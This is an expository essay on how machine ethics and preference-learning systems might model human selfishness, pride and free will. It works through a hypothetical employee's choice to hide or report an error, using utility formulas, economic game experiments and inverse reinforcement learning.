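# Selfishness, pride and free will in machine ethics

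## What does it mean for a machine to account for selfishness, pride and free will?

Machine ethics is the study of how an artificial system could reason well about right and wrong. It concerns the machine's own conduct, and Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts it with the study of privacy, surveillance or biased data, where machines are objects that people use well or badly. He also doubts that the field has one consistent central idea. On a weak reading, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting on anything, which is less than people ordinarily mean by the phrase. A stronger reading limits the field to machines that are responsible for what they do, and there may be none at present.

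Moral reasoning systems fall between those readings. They are programs that predict, advise on or judge conduct in moral terms, using rules, calculation or learning from data. Such a program might handle a single kind of dispute, or it might be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across all mental work. Either way, its builders soon have to decide how to account for the fact that people look after themselves, sometimes at others' expense, and care what others think of them. People also praise and blame one another as though everyone acted freely, an assumption that philosophers have disputed since antiquity, and the builders have to decide how to handle that too.

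### Four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor (2006) sorted machines into four kinds in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*. He later explained the scheme to general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* and made clear that it covers software as well as hardware, including a computer that only gives advice.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Examples include a digital watch, if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and a cockpit device warns the pilot that the ground is close, but neither reasons from a moral principle.

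An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information in a variety of situations and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor illustrates this with the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. He had a low opinion of the laws. The first forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and a robot that took this seriously might roam the world looking for harm to prevent. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements as an explicit agent does, and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's main example is the normal adult human.

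Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents and leave full ones to speculation, partly because he questioned the common view that ethics requires free will. Many people hold that view because humans have a weak nature and must struggle against temptation and "obsessive self-interest". Moor suggested that engineers might build a robot that resists temptation automatically, and nobody says that a chess program cannot play championship chess because it lacks free will. If Moor is right, an explicit agent could do its work without free will, though it would still need some assumption about whether the people it judges have any.

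The nearest thing to such an agent in daily use is the chat assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. A user can tell ChatGPT or Claude that she has made a mistake at work and that a colleague may suffer for it, and ask whether she has to own up. The assistant will typically recommend a course of action and give reasons. In *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, Boden wrote that people might accept moral advice from a human-level AGI if they were confident that it was open to specifically moral considerations. Users already take such advice from chat assistants, though no one has settled whether the assistants are open to those considerations.

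The assistant handles a wide variety of situations and can discuss conflicting principles, which counts in favour of calling it an explicit ethical agent. Moor proposed testing a machine's competence mainly by asking it to justify its answers, since humans disagree too much for a simple comparison of answers. That test is weaker than it looked in 2009, because a language model trained on human argument can write a persuasive case either for hiding the mistake or for reporting it.

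### Ana's case

Suppose the user, Ana, shares a project with Ben and finds that she has made an error in it. She can hide the error or report it. Hiding it protects her position but makes Ben more likely to lose his job if things go wrong. Reporting it leaves her somewhat worse off but makes him much safer.

| | Ana's expected well-being | Ben's expected well-being | Ben's chance of dismissal, as Ana believes |
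|---|---|---|---|
| Ana hides the error | 10 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Ana reports the error | 7 | 9 | 0.05 |

Well-being here means how well a person's own life goes. An expected value is an average over possible outcomes in which likelier ones count for more, so Ben's 4 and 9 already include the risk to his job. The numbers are invented, and comparing them requires the large assumption that Ana's well-being and Ben's fit on one scale. On that assumption, hiding the error raises Ana's expected well-being by 3 points and lowers Ben's by 5.

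Someone who wants a machine to "account for" Ana's selfishness or pride might be asking for any of three things.

One is predicting what Ana will do. To do this, the machine needs her own stakes, 10 against 7, and an estimate of how much Ben's 4 and 9 matter to her. It doesn't have to approve or disapprove.

Accounting for selfishness or pride can also mean deciding how much each person's gain should count. Should each of Ana's 3 points count as much as each of Ben's 5? If part of her gain is the pleasure of outshining Ben, should that part count at all? The well-being figures that earlier served as evidence about a decision are now considerations to weigh in making one.

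The last is judging fault. Suppose Ana has hidden the error. Fear for her own position might excuse her a little, or the self-serving motive might make the wrong worse. The chances of dismissal matter here because what she believed about the risk to Ben when she chose affects how badly she acted.

Predicting how people will behave, weighing their interests and judging blame are separate tasks, and a system can do one well and another badly. Moor suggested that a robot might have distributed aid more competently and fairly than people did after Hurricane Katrina. But a relief program that gave every household's needs the right weight could still fail to predict selfish conduct. If it took every claim at face value, households that exaggerated would get most of the water. An advertising system might forecast very accurately which customers will pay extra for a watch their neighbours cannot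 afford, yet have no way to judge whether that wish deserves to be satisfied. A program could also foresee that Ana will hide the error and rightly advise her against it, but then wrongly excuse her because her choice was foreseeable.

A machine's competence also does not settle who should decide. Moor points out that someone may justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot knows perfectly well what she ought to have.

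### Self-interest, selfishness and two kinds of pride

Self-interest is concern for one's own well-being, and much of it is legitimate. Ana may want to keep her job, for example, and nobody should hold that against her. Selfishness is giving one's own well-being more weight against other people's than is justified. Data about Ana's behaviour therefore cannot show by itself that she is selfish. It might show how much weight she gives to Ben's well-being, but somebody still has to judge how much weight is justified.

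Pride needs a similar division. Achievement pride is satisfaction in something one has done or is, without reference to being above others. Comparative pride is satisfaction in being better off or better regarded than someone else. If Ana is proud of being a careful worker, she may want to correct the error, because careful workers do, or to hide it, because she hates to admit to one. If she enjoys being better regarded than Ben, she benefits directly from damage to his reputation, which gives her a reason to hide the error that is separate from keeping her job.

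Moral traditions have judged pride differently. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle made proper pride the virtue of a person who thinks himself worthy of great things and is. Christian writers from Augustine onwards treated pride as a root of other sins, in which a person loves his own elevation and refuses to submit to God.

### Does everyone act for themselves anyway?

A sceptic may say that distinguishing self-interest from selfishness is pointless because people only ever act for their own good. This view is called psychological egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. It allows for helping others as a means to the helper's own welfare. It also allows for weakness of will, since a person can aim at her own good and fail to achieve it.

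Ethical egoism holds that an act is morally required if and only if, and because, it maximises the agent's own self-interest. A psychological egoist says that whatever Ana does, she will ultimately be doing it for herself, whereas an ethical egoist compares the 10 and the 7 and tells her to hide the error.

Ethical egoists can justify many ordinary duties. Everyone needs other people's cooperation, so keeping promises and treating others as if they mattered is usually in one's own interest. The argument fails when the other person can neither return a favour nor retaliate. Most people think they must save a drowning stranger if they easily can, even when the stranger will never be able to help them in return. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, describes an older form of egoism that avoids this problem. Many ancient philosophers held that a person's good consists largely in acting virtuously.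 On that view, Ana's self-interest, properly understood, would favour reporting.

Psychological egoism is supposed to be a factual theory, but it is hard to test. *Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) gives the example of Pam, who risks her life to save Jim from a burning building. The egoist says that she was seeking her own benefit, whether or not she is aware of it, so asking her would not settle the question. She may have wanted to escape years of guilt. That could be true of some rescuers, but nobody has shown that it is true of all of them.

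Egoists can also reply that Pam did what she most wanted and so must have acted in her own interest. This makes the theory true by definition, and therefore uninformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. Both did what they most wanted, so on this definition of "self-interested" they were equally selfish, and the term no longer distinguishes selfish acts from selfless ones.

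The psychologist Daniel Batson found a better way to test psychological egoism. People who feel more empathy for someone in need help more, and egoists can explain this in several ways. If empathic people help only to end their own distress, they should help less when they can easily escape the situation. If they fear what others will think, they should help less in secret. If they want to avoid guilt, they should help less when they believe that few others have volunteered. Batson found none of these effects. An egoist can still object that the subjects did not believe leaving the room would end their distress, but the experiments seriously weaken the case for psychological egoism.

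A weaker claim survives, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism. It holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and that they do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when the gain goes to friends, family or favourite causes. This is a more sensible starting point than universal selfishness for a program that has to predict conduct. But it does not support a confident prediction about Ana, who would give up 3 points so that a colleague could gain 5.

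### Determinism, free will and blame

Judging fault requires different terms. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* separates it from two ideas that people often confuse with it, fatalism and predictability. Fatalism holds that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Predictability is about what someone could work out in advance. Parts of a world could be highly predictable even if its laws left some things open, and a deterministic world could be too complicated for anyone inside it to forecast. So a program's correct prediction of Ana's choice doesn't prove that the choice was determined, and the program's designers need not assume that it was.

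Free will is a kind of control over one's choices that makes them "up to" the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common ways to understand this control, which are that the person could have chosen otherwise or that she is the true source of what she does. Many philosophers require both. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has such control and whether determinism would take it away.

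They care largely because of moral responsibility. In the sense most at issue, a person is morally responsible for a wrong act if she deserves blame for it. In one weaker sense, she is answerable for an act if others can fairly ask her why she did it and whether she thinks it was right. Others can ask Ana these questions without deciding what she deserves.

"Deserves" is ambiguous. Basic desert, a term from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, means deserving blame or praise simply because of what one did, understanding its moral status, whatever good or harm the blame or praise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) isolates the idea by imagining an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when punishment can no longer deter or reform anybody. If it would still be fitting for the judge to treat the wicked even slightly worse than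 the good, that can only be because the wicked deserve it in the basic sense. Forward-looking blame is instead justified by its effects, since it can protect people, repair a relationship or improve the wrongdoer.

Blame here means a response to a person for something wrong or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets aside the causal sense, in which a hurricane may be "to blame" for a wrecked harbour. Many philosophers also hold that it is possible to judge someone blameworthy without blaming her. For example, a criminal can see that his partner's crime was wrong and merely admire his partner's skill. Some theories hold that blame requires an emotion such as resentment. If they are right, a program without feelings could judge Ana blameworthy but could not blame her.

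Suppose Ana hides the error and Ben is dismissed. Her silence might not have caused his dismissal, since she estimated a 0.05 risk that he would be dismissed even if she reported the error. How much she is at fault depends partly on her belief that hiding it would raise that risk to 0.30. Neither estimate determines her basic desert, meaning whether she deserves to suffer for hiding the error even if her suffering would help nobody.

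## Can self-interest and pride be written into a formal model of a person?

To predict whether Ana will hide her error, a machine needs a description of what she wants. Economists describe a person's wants with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. This definition doesn't require the person to be selfish. If Ana would rather Ben kept his job, her utility is higher when he keeps it, even if she doesn't otherwise benefit.

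### Caring, envy and pride as coefficients

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) gives a very simple utility function that includes concern for other people. He wants machines to learn what people prefer and help them get it, so he needs a way to write down preferences about other people's lives. He separates a person's own well-being, such as her safety and comfort, from her concern for anyone else's. Whether the two can be neatly separated is disputable, and he sets that question aside.

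Write w_A for Ana's well-being and w_B for Ben's. Her utility is then:

U_A = w_A + C·w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

C measures caring. If C is 0.7, a point of well-being for Ben is worth 0.7 of a point of her own to Ana. E measures envy, which costs her something for every point by which Ben is ahead of her. P measures pride, which pays her something for every point by which she is ahead of Ben. Collecting the terms gives:

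U_A = (1 + E + P)w_A + (C − E − P)w_B

So envy and pride both raise the weight Ana puts on her own well-being and lower the weight she puts on Ben's. The expected values from Ana's case, (10, 4) if she hides the error and (7, 9) if she reports it, can go directly into the formula.

| C | E | P | Ana's utility if she hides | Ana's utility if she reports | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | Hides |
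| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | Reports |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14 | 12.9 | Hides |

Ana cares about Ben as much in the last row as in the row above. A little envy and pride change her choice, because her own points now count 1.2 each and Ben's only 0.5.

She loses 3 points by reporting and Ben gains 5, so she reports only if 5(C − E − P) is greater than 3(1 + E + P). Her caring, C, must therefore exceed 0.6 + 1.6(E + P). This threshold is 0.6 without envy or pride, but it rises to 0.92 with 0.1 of each, and she would then have to care about Ben nearly as much as about herself.

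If E and P together exceed C, the weight on Ben's well-being turns negative and Ana is better off whenever he is worse off. Russell points out that pride and envy then have the same effect as sadism. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who visited Bangladesh after a flood and met a farmer who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children. When Sachs said he must be terribly sad, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. If the farmer meant it, his envy outweighed his own losses.

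The formula doesn't specify why Ana cares about Ben. Some economists think that people help others for the "warm glow" of helping, which would make C a disguised form of self-interest. Russell thinks machines should allow for this possibility, but he gives people the benefit of the doubt. Ana's motive may not affect whether she reports the error, but it would if she could get the same glow more easily, say by buying Ben lunch.

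Some economists also let Ana care about Ben's whole utility and not just his well-being. If he cares about hers too, each one's utility depends on the other's, which creates a loop. With only two people, the loop often has a solution. Suppose Ana gives Ben's utility a weight of 0.7 and Ben gives hers a weight of 0.5. Her utility is then (w_A + 0.7w_B) divided by 0.65, which is 1 minus the product of the two weights. Dividing both options by 0.65 doesn't change which is larger, so she still reports. If the two weights multiply to 1 or more, the effects don't shrink with each pass around the loop, and the formula stops making sense.

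A more serious problem is that E and P appear only as a sum. The envy and pride terms both raise Ana's utility when she is ahead and lower it when she is behind, so the formula cannot describe someone who hates being behind but takes no pleasure in being ahead. Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified. He adds that pride and envy usually attach to visible things such as status and possessions, and much less to how well somebody's life is really going. Ana may envy Ben's standing in the office without knowing how many weekends he gave up for it.

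P covers only comparative pride. If Ana is proud of being a careful worker, the model has to include that satisfaction in w_A, which doesn't distinguish it from her salary.

### Being behind and being ahead

One way to separate envy from comparative pride is to use different coefficients depending on who is ahead. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function of this kind. Almost all economic models at the time assumed that people pursue only their own material interest. Fehr and Schmidt assumed instead that some people are inequity averse, meaning that they will give up some money to make an outcome more equal. For two people, with x standing for money, the function is:

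U_A = x_A − α·max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β·max(x_A − x_B, 0)

Here "max" is the larger of the two quantities in brackets, so at most one of the penalties applies at a time. Ana's utility falls by α for every unit she is behind and by β for every unit she is ahead. If β is 0.5 and she is ahead, she doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to Ben. If α is 4 and she is behind, she will give up a dollar to destroy $1.25 of his. In larger groups she averages the gaps between herself and each of the others and ignores the gaps among them.

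Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never greater than α, because people mind being behind more than they mind being ahead. They also kept β between 0 and 1, since a person with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead.

Ana's case turns out badly for Ben under this model. If we use well-being in place of money, hiding the error leaves Ana 6 points ahead of Ben and is worth 10 − 6β to her. Reporting it leaves her 2 points behind and is worth 7 − 2α. If α is 0.5, reporting is worth 6, and she reports only if β is greater than two thirds. Fehr and Schmidt do not allow β to be larger than α, so on their assumptions Ana always hides the error when α is 0.5. In general, she reports it only if β exceeds 0.5 + α/3, and a permitted β can be that high only if α is above 0.75.

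The reason is that an inequity-averse person values Ben's gains only until he catches up. After that they count against reporting. Ana would like it best if reporting left Ben at 7, level with her, and his last 2 points are a cost to her. In Russell's formula a caring Ana with no envy or pride is glad of all 5. (There is also some violence in applying the model to expected well-being. It treats Ana as comparing her prospects with Ben's, when she might instead compare how each of them actually ends up.)

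A negative β represents comparative pride, because it turns the penalty for being ahead into a reward. With a β of −0.2, hiding the error is worth 11.2 to Ana instead of 10. Because α is a separate number, the model can also describe someone who enjoys being ahead but isn't much bothered by being behind, or the reverse.

Fehr and Schmidt wrote that people with negative values of β "clearly exist". They ruled these values out because such people would make virtually no difference in the experiments they wanted to explain. That is a fair reason for simplifying a theory of those experiments, but it doesn't apply to an office. If Ana had a β of −0.2 and were already ahead of Ben, she would give up a point of her own well-being to reduce his by more than 6 points. A program that set β to zero would never predict this.

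### How selfish people are in experiments

The coefficients so far are invented. To find out what real ones might be, economists have paid strangers to divide money anonymously.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Two people who cared only about money would settle on an offer of almost nothing, since the responder would prefer even a cent to nothing. In a 2004 survey of 75 results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum on average and responders refused 16 per cent of the offers.

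Proposers rarely made very low offers. Across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent were below a fifth. Oosterbeek and his colleagues found that larger stakes make people somewhat less generous and less likely to refuse. Even then, people do not simply maximise their money. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum equalled three months' income for the participants, and 57 per cent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 per cent.

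Refusals in the ultimatum game are good evidence that not everyone is selfish. A responder who turns down a fifth of the money in an anonymous, one-shot game gives up money to leave a stranger with nothing. But these refusals are not evidence of kindness. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, they come from α, the dislike of having less than the other player.

The generous offers do not by themselves show that proposers are unselfish. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder accepts any share of at least α/(1 + 2α). To match the experiments, they assumed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. A proposer who knows these figures and cares only about money can expect 0.45 of the sum if he offers a quarter, because 60 per cent of responders accept. If he offers a third, 90 per cent accept and he can expect 0.60. Everyone accepts four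 ninths, but that leaves him with only 0.56, so he does best by offering a third.

Their figures for α were probably too high for people in general. They imply an average of 0.85, but *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and computer science and found an average of 0.426. At that value, Ana would still need a β of about 0.64 to report her error.

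In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse the split. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred such experiments and found that 64 per cent of dictators gave something, with an average gift of 28 per cent. The average in ultimatum games is 40 per cent, which suggests that some of the generosity there comes from fear of refusal, though the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

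More than a third of dictators in the dictator game gave nothing, so purely self-interested behaviour is common but not the norm. The rest were a little more generous than Kavka's predominant egoists, who make small sacrifices mostly when others gain a great deal, because each dollar a dictator gave up brought a stranger only one dollar.

Neither formula fits these results well. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with a β above 0.5 gives exactly half and one with a β below 0.5 gives nothing. But in a study by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that each extra dollar of advantage may bother people more than the last, which would make modest gifts reasonable. Russell's formula has a similar fault. Without envy or pride, a dictator with a C below 1 keeps everything and one with a C above 1 gives everything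 away.

With a C of 0.7, Ana would give nothing in a dictator game, and an observer might conclude that she is selfish. But she would still report her error at work, because Ben would gain 5 points and she would lose 3.

### Do the games measure preferences?

Several results cast doubt on the assumption made so far, that people arrive at the laboratory with settled preferences about money for themselves and others and that their choices reveal those preferences.

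In 2007 and 2008 John List and Nicholas Bardsley published dictator experiments in which the dictator could also take money from the other player. Someone who chooses to give two dollars when she could give less should, in most cases, still give two dollars when she can also take. Engel's analysis had found no statistically significant effect of the option to take. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014 and found that the option significantly reduced giving, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to reproduce published research. The rest of Engel's results held up. Perhaps many dictators give because the experiment seems to be about giving, and keeping everything is the meanest thing it lets them do. When they can also take money, keeping what they have may look decent by comparison.

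In the 1990s Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that dictators gave about half as much when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Fehr and Schmidt mention evidence that people cooperate more when a game is called the "community game" than when the same game is called the "Wall Street Game". They reasonably reply that a friendly name may leave people's preferences unchanged but make them more hopeful about how the other player will behave. It is harder to see how this reply could help with the dictator game, where the other player does nothing.

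Responders also react to the proposer's intentions. Sally Blount ran an ultimatum game in which some responders knew that a random device had set the offer and others knew that the proposer had chosen it. Some people refused unequal offers even from the device, so they evidently disliked the inequality itself. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had made the offer, so a single α cannot describe the same responder in both situations. Fehr and Schmidt accept this and treat α as a summary of several motives, which may include a wish to punish unkindness.

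The rules of the game can also make fair-minded people look selfish. Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete to make a deal with one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest offer. In each of four countries, the responder was getting practically all the money within five or six rounds, even though people there made generous offers in the ordinary ultimatum game. Fehr and Schmidt showed that inequity-averse proposers would behave the same way. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each may as well try to make the deal.

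In a typical experiment on cooperation, each of four players can pay into a common pot, and every dollar in the pot pays 50 cents to each player. Each dollar contributed therefore returns two dollars to the group but loses the contributor 50 cents. By the last round about 73 per cent of players contribute nothing. When players can pay to punish those who hold back, about 80 per cent contribute everything they have.

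Findings conflict even on which societies are more generous. *Social preferences across different populations* notes that people in societies where markets play a larger part in life seem to offer more in both games, but that Engel found players in less developed countries give more in the dictator game.

People pay money to help or hurt strangers they will never meet, and pure self-interest cannot explain this, so I would not conclude from all this that the preferences are imaginary. But a coefficient measured in one setting may not hold in another, which is a serious problem for any machine that has to infer Ana's C or β from what she did last month. If her employer ranks staff against each other and fires the lowest, she might hide an error that she would have reported elsewhere.

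### Pride in how one looks

Hoffman's result suggests that some dictators gave money so that others would think well of them. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled this motive. A person in their model benefits from a generous act itself, from any reward attached to it, and from what it leads others to believe about her. The last benefit depends on how visible the act is and how much she cares about seeming a good person.

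In the version of the example where Ana hides her error, hiding it scores 14 points and reporting it scores 12.9. Suppose that her colleagues rate her honesty at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, that they would raise the rating to 0.8 if she reported the error, and that a full unit of reputation is worth 5 points to her. Reporting now scores an extra 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.1-point gap, so she reports the error.

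Bénabou and Tirole used their model to explain why rewards sometimes backfire. Suppose Ana's firm starts paying a bonus to people who report their own errors. Her colleagues can no longer tell whether she is honest or wants the money, so they raise their estimate of her honesty only to 0.6. Her gain in reputation falls from 1.5 points to 0.5. She goes back to hiding the error unless the bonus is worth more than 0.6 of a point to her. Neither Russell's formula nor Fehr and Schmidt's predicts this, because in both an extra payment for reporting can only make reporting more attractive.

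The audience can also be Ana herself. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so she may report the error partly so that she can later think of herself as honest. This version comes close to achievement pride, and it works even if nobody else finds out. In the version with colleagues, Ana wants to be well regarded, but not necessarily better regarded than Ben. Comparison still matters indirectly, because owning up earns little credit in an office where everyone does it.

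However, the model requires a lot of information. A machine using it would have to know how Ana thinks her colleagues would judge her, and if she reported an error, they would judge her competence as well as her honesty. If she expected to lose more respect for carelessness than she gained for candour, the same concern for reputation would lead her to hide the error.

### Pride as approval of one's own act

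In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins classified emotions by what a person is reacting to and how she judges it. She is pleased or displeased at events according to her goals, and approves or disapproves of actions according to her standards. They define pride as approval of one's own praiseworthy action. It is stronger when the action is more praiseworthy or goes further beyond what people would expect. A person can also be proud of what someone else has done if she identifies with them closely enough, as a parent does with a child.

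This is achievement pride. Ortony and his colleagues treat pleasure at another person's misfortune as a separate emotion, gloating. If Ana enjoys watching Ben's reputation suffer, Russell would put that under P, but Ortony and his colleagues would not count it as pride.

Their account also explains why Ana's pride in her work could favour either choice. It depends on whether her standard is that decent people admit their errors or that good workers don't make them, and her well-being figures don't include that information. But the account only classifies emotions and gives no exchange rate between them and other goods. A machine could not use it to work out whether Ana would give up 3 points for the pride of reporting the error.

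### Whose standards?

People may take many of their standards from those around them. Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation* that pride evolved to make people pursue and advertise what others value, so that others will treat them better. If so, people should expect to feel proudest of whatever their audience values most.

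Sznycer and colleagues tested whether people's pride in a trait tracks how much others value it. In 16 industrial countries, some participants rated how highly they would value a person with a given trait or achievement, and others rated how proud they would be to have it themselves. The two sets of ratings matched closely. They also matched between countries. For example, the more South Koreans valued a trait, the prouder Swiss participants said they would be of it. The same pattern appeared in 10 small-scale societies. Other pleasant emotions did not track the audience's values in this way, which suggests that the ratings reflect something particular to pride rather than just a general liking for good things.

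People rated imagined situations, so their ratings show how proud they expect to be, which may differ from how proud they are or what they would do about it. The agreement is also between averages, so it could be very close even if many individuals were proud of things their neighbours thought worthless. The ratings don't establish the evolutionary explanation, since people who learned their standards from others would show much the same agreement.

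The pride in these studies is mostly pride in what an audience would judge to be an achievement. Scrivner and colleagues treat envy separately, as a response to a rival's superiority that can lead people to harm the rival even when they also harm themselves. This is a reason for a formal model to separate pride from envy, as Fehr and Schmidt's α and β do and Russell's formula does not.

They also describe two emotions that affect Ana's choice but have no coefficient in either formula. People feel shame when they risk losing others' good opinion, and it leads them to conceal damaging information. People feel guilt when they have given too little weight to somebody who matters, and it leads them to confess and make amends whether or not anyone else knows. Ana will tend to hide her error if she is mainly ashamed of it and to report it if she feels guilty about the risk to Ben, even if she cares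 about him equally in both cases.

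## Can a machine learn how selfish or proud someone is from behaviour?

The formulas so far predict choices from motives. Given Ana's C, E and P, a machine can work out whether she will hide her error. In practice, the machine observes her choices and has to infer the coefficients from them.

### Working backwards

Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and a program learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Ana's reward function is the same as her utility function.

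In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first methods, which looked for the reward function that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. But people often fail to do what is best by their own standards, so most later methods assume that they are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually pick the option they prefer and make fewer mistakes as the difference between the options grows. In the standard version, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If reporting the error is worth d more to Ana than hiding it, she reports it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

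Suppose a machine thinks it equally likely that Ana doesn't care about Ben at all (C = 0) or that she cares a good deal (C = 0.7), with no envy or pride in either case. If C is 0, reporting the error is worth 3 points less to her than hiding it, and she reports it 5 per cent of the time. If C is 0.7, reporting is worth half a point more, and she reports it 62 per cent of the time. The machine then observes her choice and gives more weight to the value of C that made that choice more likely. If she reports the error, the probability that she cares rises from 50 to 93 per cent. If she hides it, the probability falls only to 28 per cent, because a caring Ana would still hide it 38 per cent of the time.

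Watching more of Ana's choices helps, particularly when she has to give up different amounts to benefit Ben. If she would give up 3 points when Ben gains 8 but not when he gains 5, then her C is between 0.375 and 0.6, assuming she makes no mistakes.

Psychologists use a similar procedure, called inverse planning, to model how people interpret one another's behaviour. These models often infer a person's beliefs and wants together. If Ana hid the error because she thought Ben was in no danger, her choice shows very little about how much she cares about him.

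### Different motives, same choices

The example left out envy and pride. If we include them, we can't learn C from choices between points for Ana and points for Ben, however many we observe.

Write k for E + P, the combined strength of envy and pride. Russell's formula then becomes:

U_A = (1 + k)w_A + (C − k)w_B

Dividing a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which option comes out ahead. Dividing this one by 1 + k gives:

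U_A/(1 + k) = w_A + [(C − k)/(1 + k)]·w_B

Only the ratio (C − k)/(1 + k) affects what Ana chooses. If her C is 0.7 and her k is 0.2, the ratio is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42, so she makes the same choices as someone with a C of 0.42 and no envy or pride.

| C | k | Ratio | Her choice | Her choice if k fell to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | Hides | Hides |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 | Hides | Reports |
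| 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Hides | Reports |

The woman in the last row cares more about Ben than about herself, and she also badly wants to beat him. All three will give up a point only if Ben gains at least 2.4.

The machine can't detect envy or pride from people's mistakes either. Envy and pride make the differences between Ana's options larger, so under the noisy rule she would choose a little more consistently. But careful people also choose more consistently, and the machine can't tell whether Ana is consistent because she is careful or because she is proud.

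These differences don't affect predictions of Ana's choices as long as her circumstances stay the same. But if her firm stopped ranking its staff and her envy and pride disappeared, the women in the last two rows would start reporting their errors, while the woman in the first row would not. The difference also matters when a machine has to decide which of her wishes deserve weight.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula separates more, because Ana's choices when she is behind Ben reveal α and her choices when she is ahead reveal β. A machine could therefore learn that she hates to trail but doesn't mind leading. But β still combines concern for Ben with pride. Suppose Ana has a C of 0.7 and, when she is ahead, enjoys each point of her lead at a rate P of 0.1. She will then act as though her β were (C − P)/(1 + C), which is about 0.35. For someone with a C of 0.55 and no pride, β is also about 0.35.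 A negative β would show that Ana's pride outweighs her concern, but she could still be proud if β were positive.

### Selfish or irrational?

So far the machine has assumed that Ana's choices roughly follow her preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what the machine could learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the actions.

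Even a machine that knew exactly what a person would do in any situation couldn't tell from this what she wants. Any reward function can be paired with a planner, the process that turns wants into actions, that produces her actual behaviour regardless of the reward. She might want nothing and act as she does anyway. She might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does at each moment, or she might want the opposite and get everything wrong.

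Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the silly explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour, and the silly ones contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation, in which she cares about Ben but panics under pressure, also has to describe the panic, so it will probably be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation adds almost nothing to its length. So the theory that Ana wants to ruin Ben and always does the opposite of what would ruin him is about as simple as the theory that she wishes him well.

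The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these claims about simplicity are less rigorous than the one-line proof. But they make it doubtful that more data and a general preference for simplicity will be enough. The machine also needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It can't get these from observation alone. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

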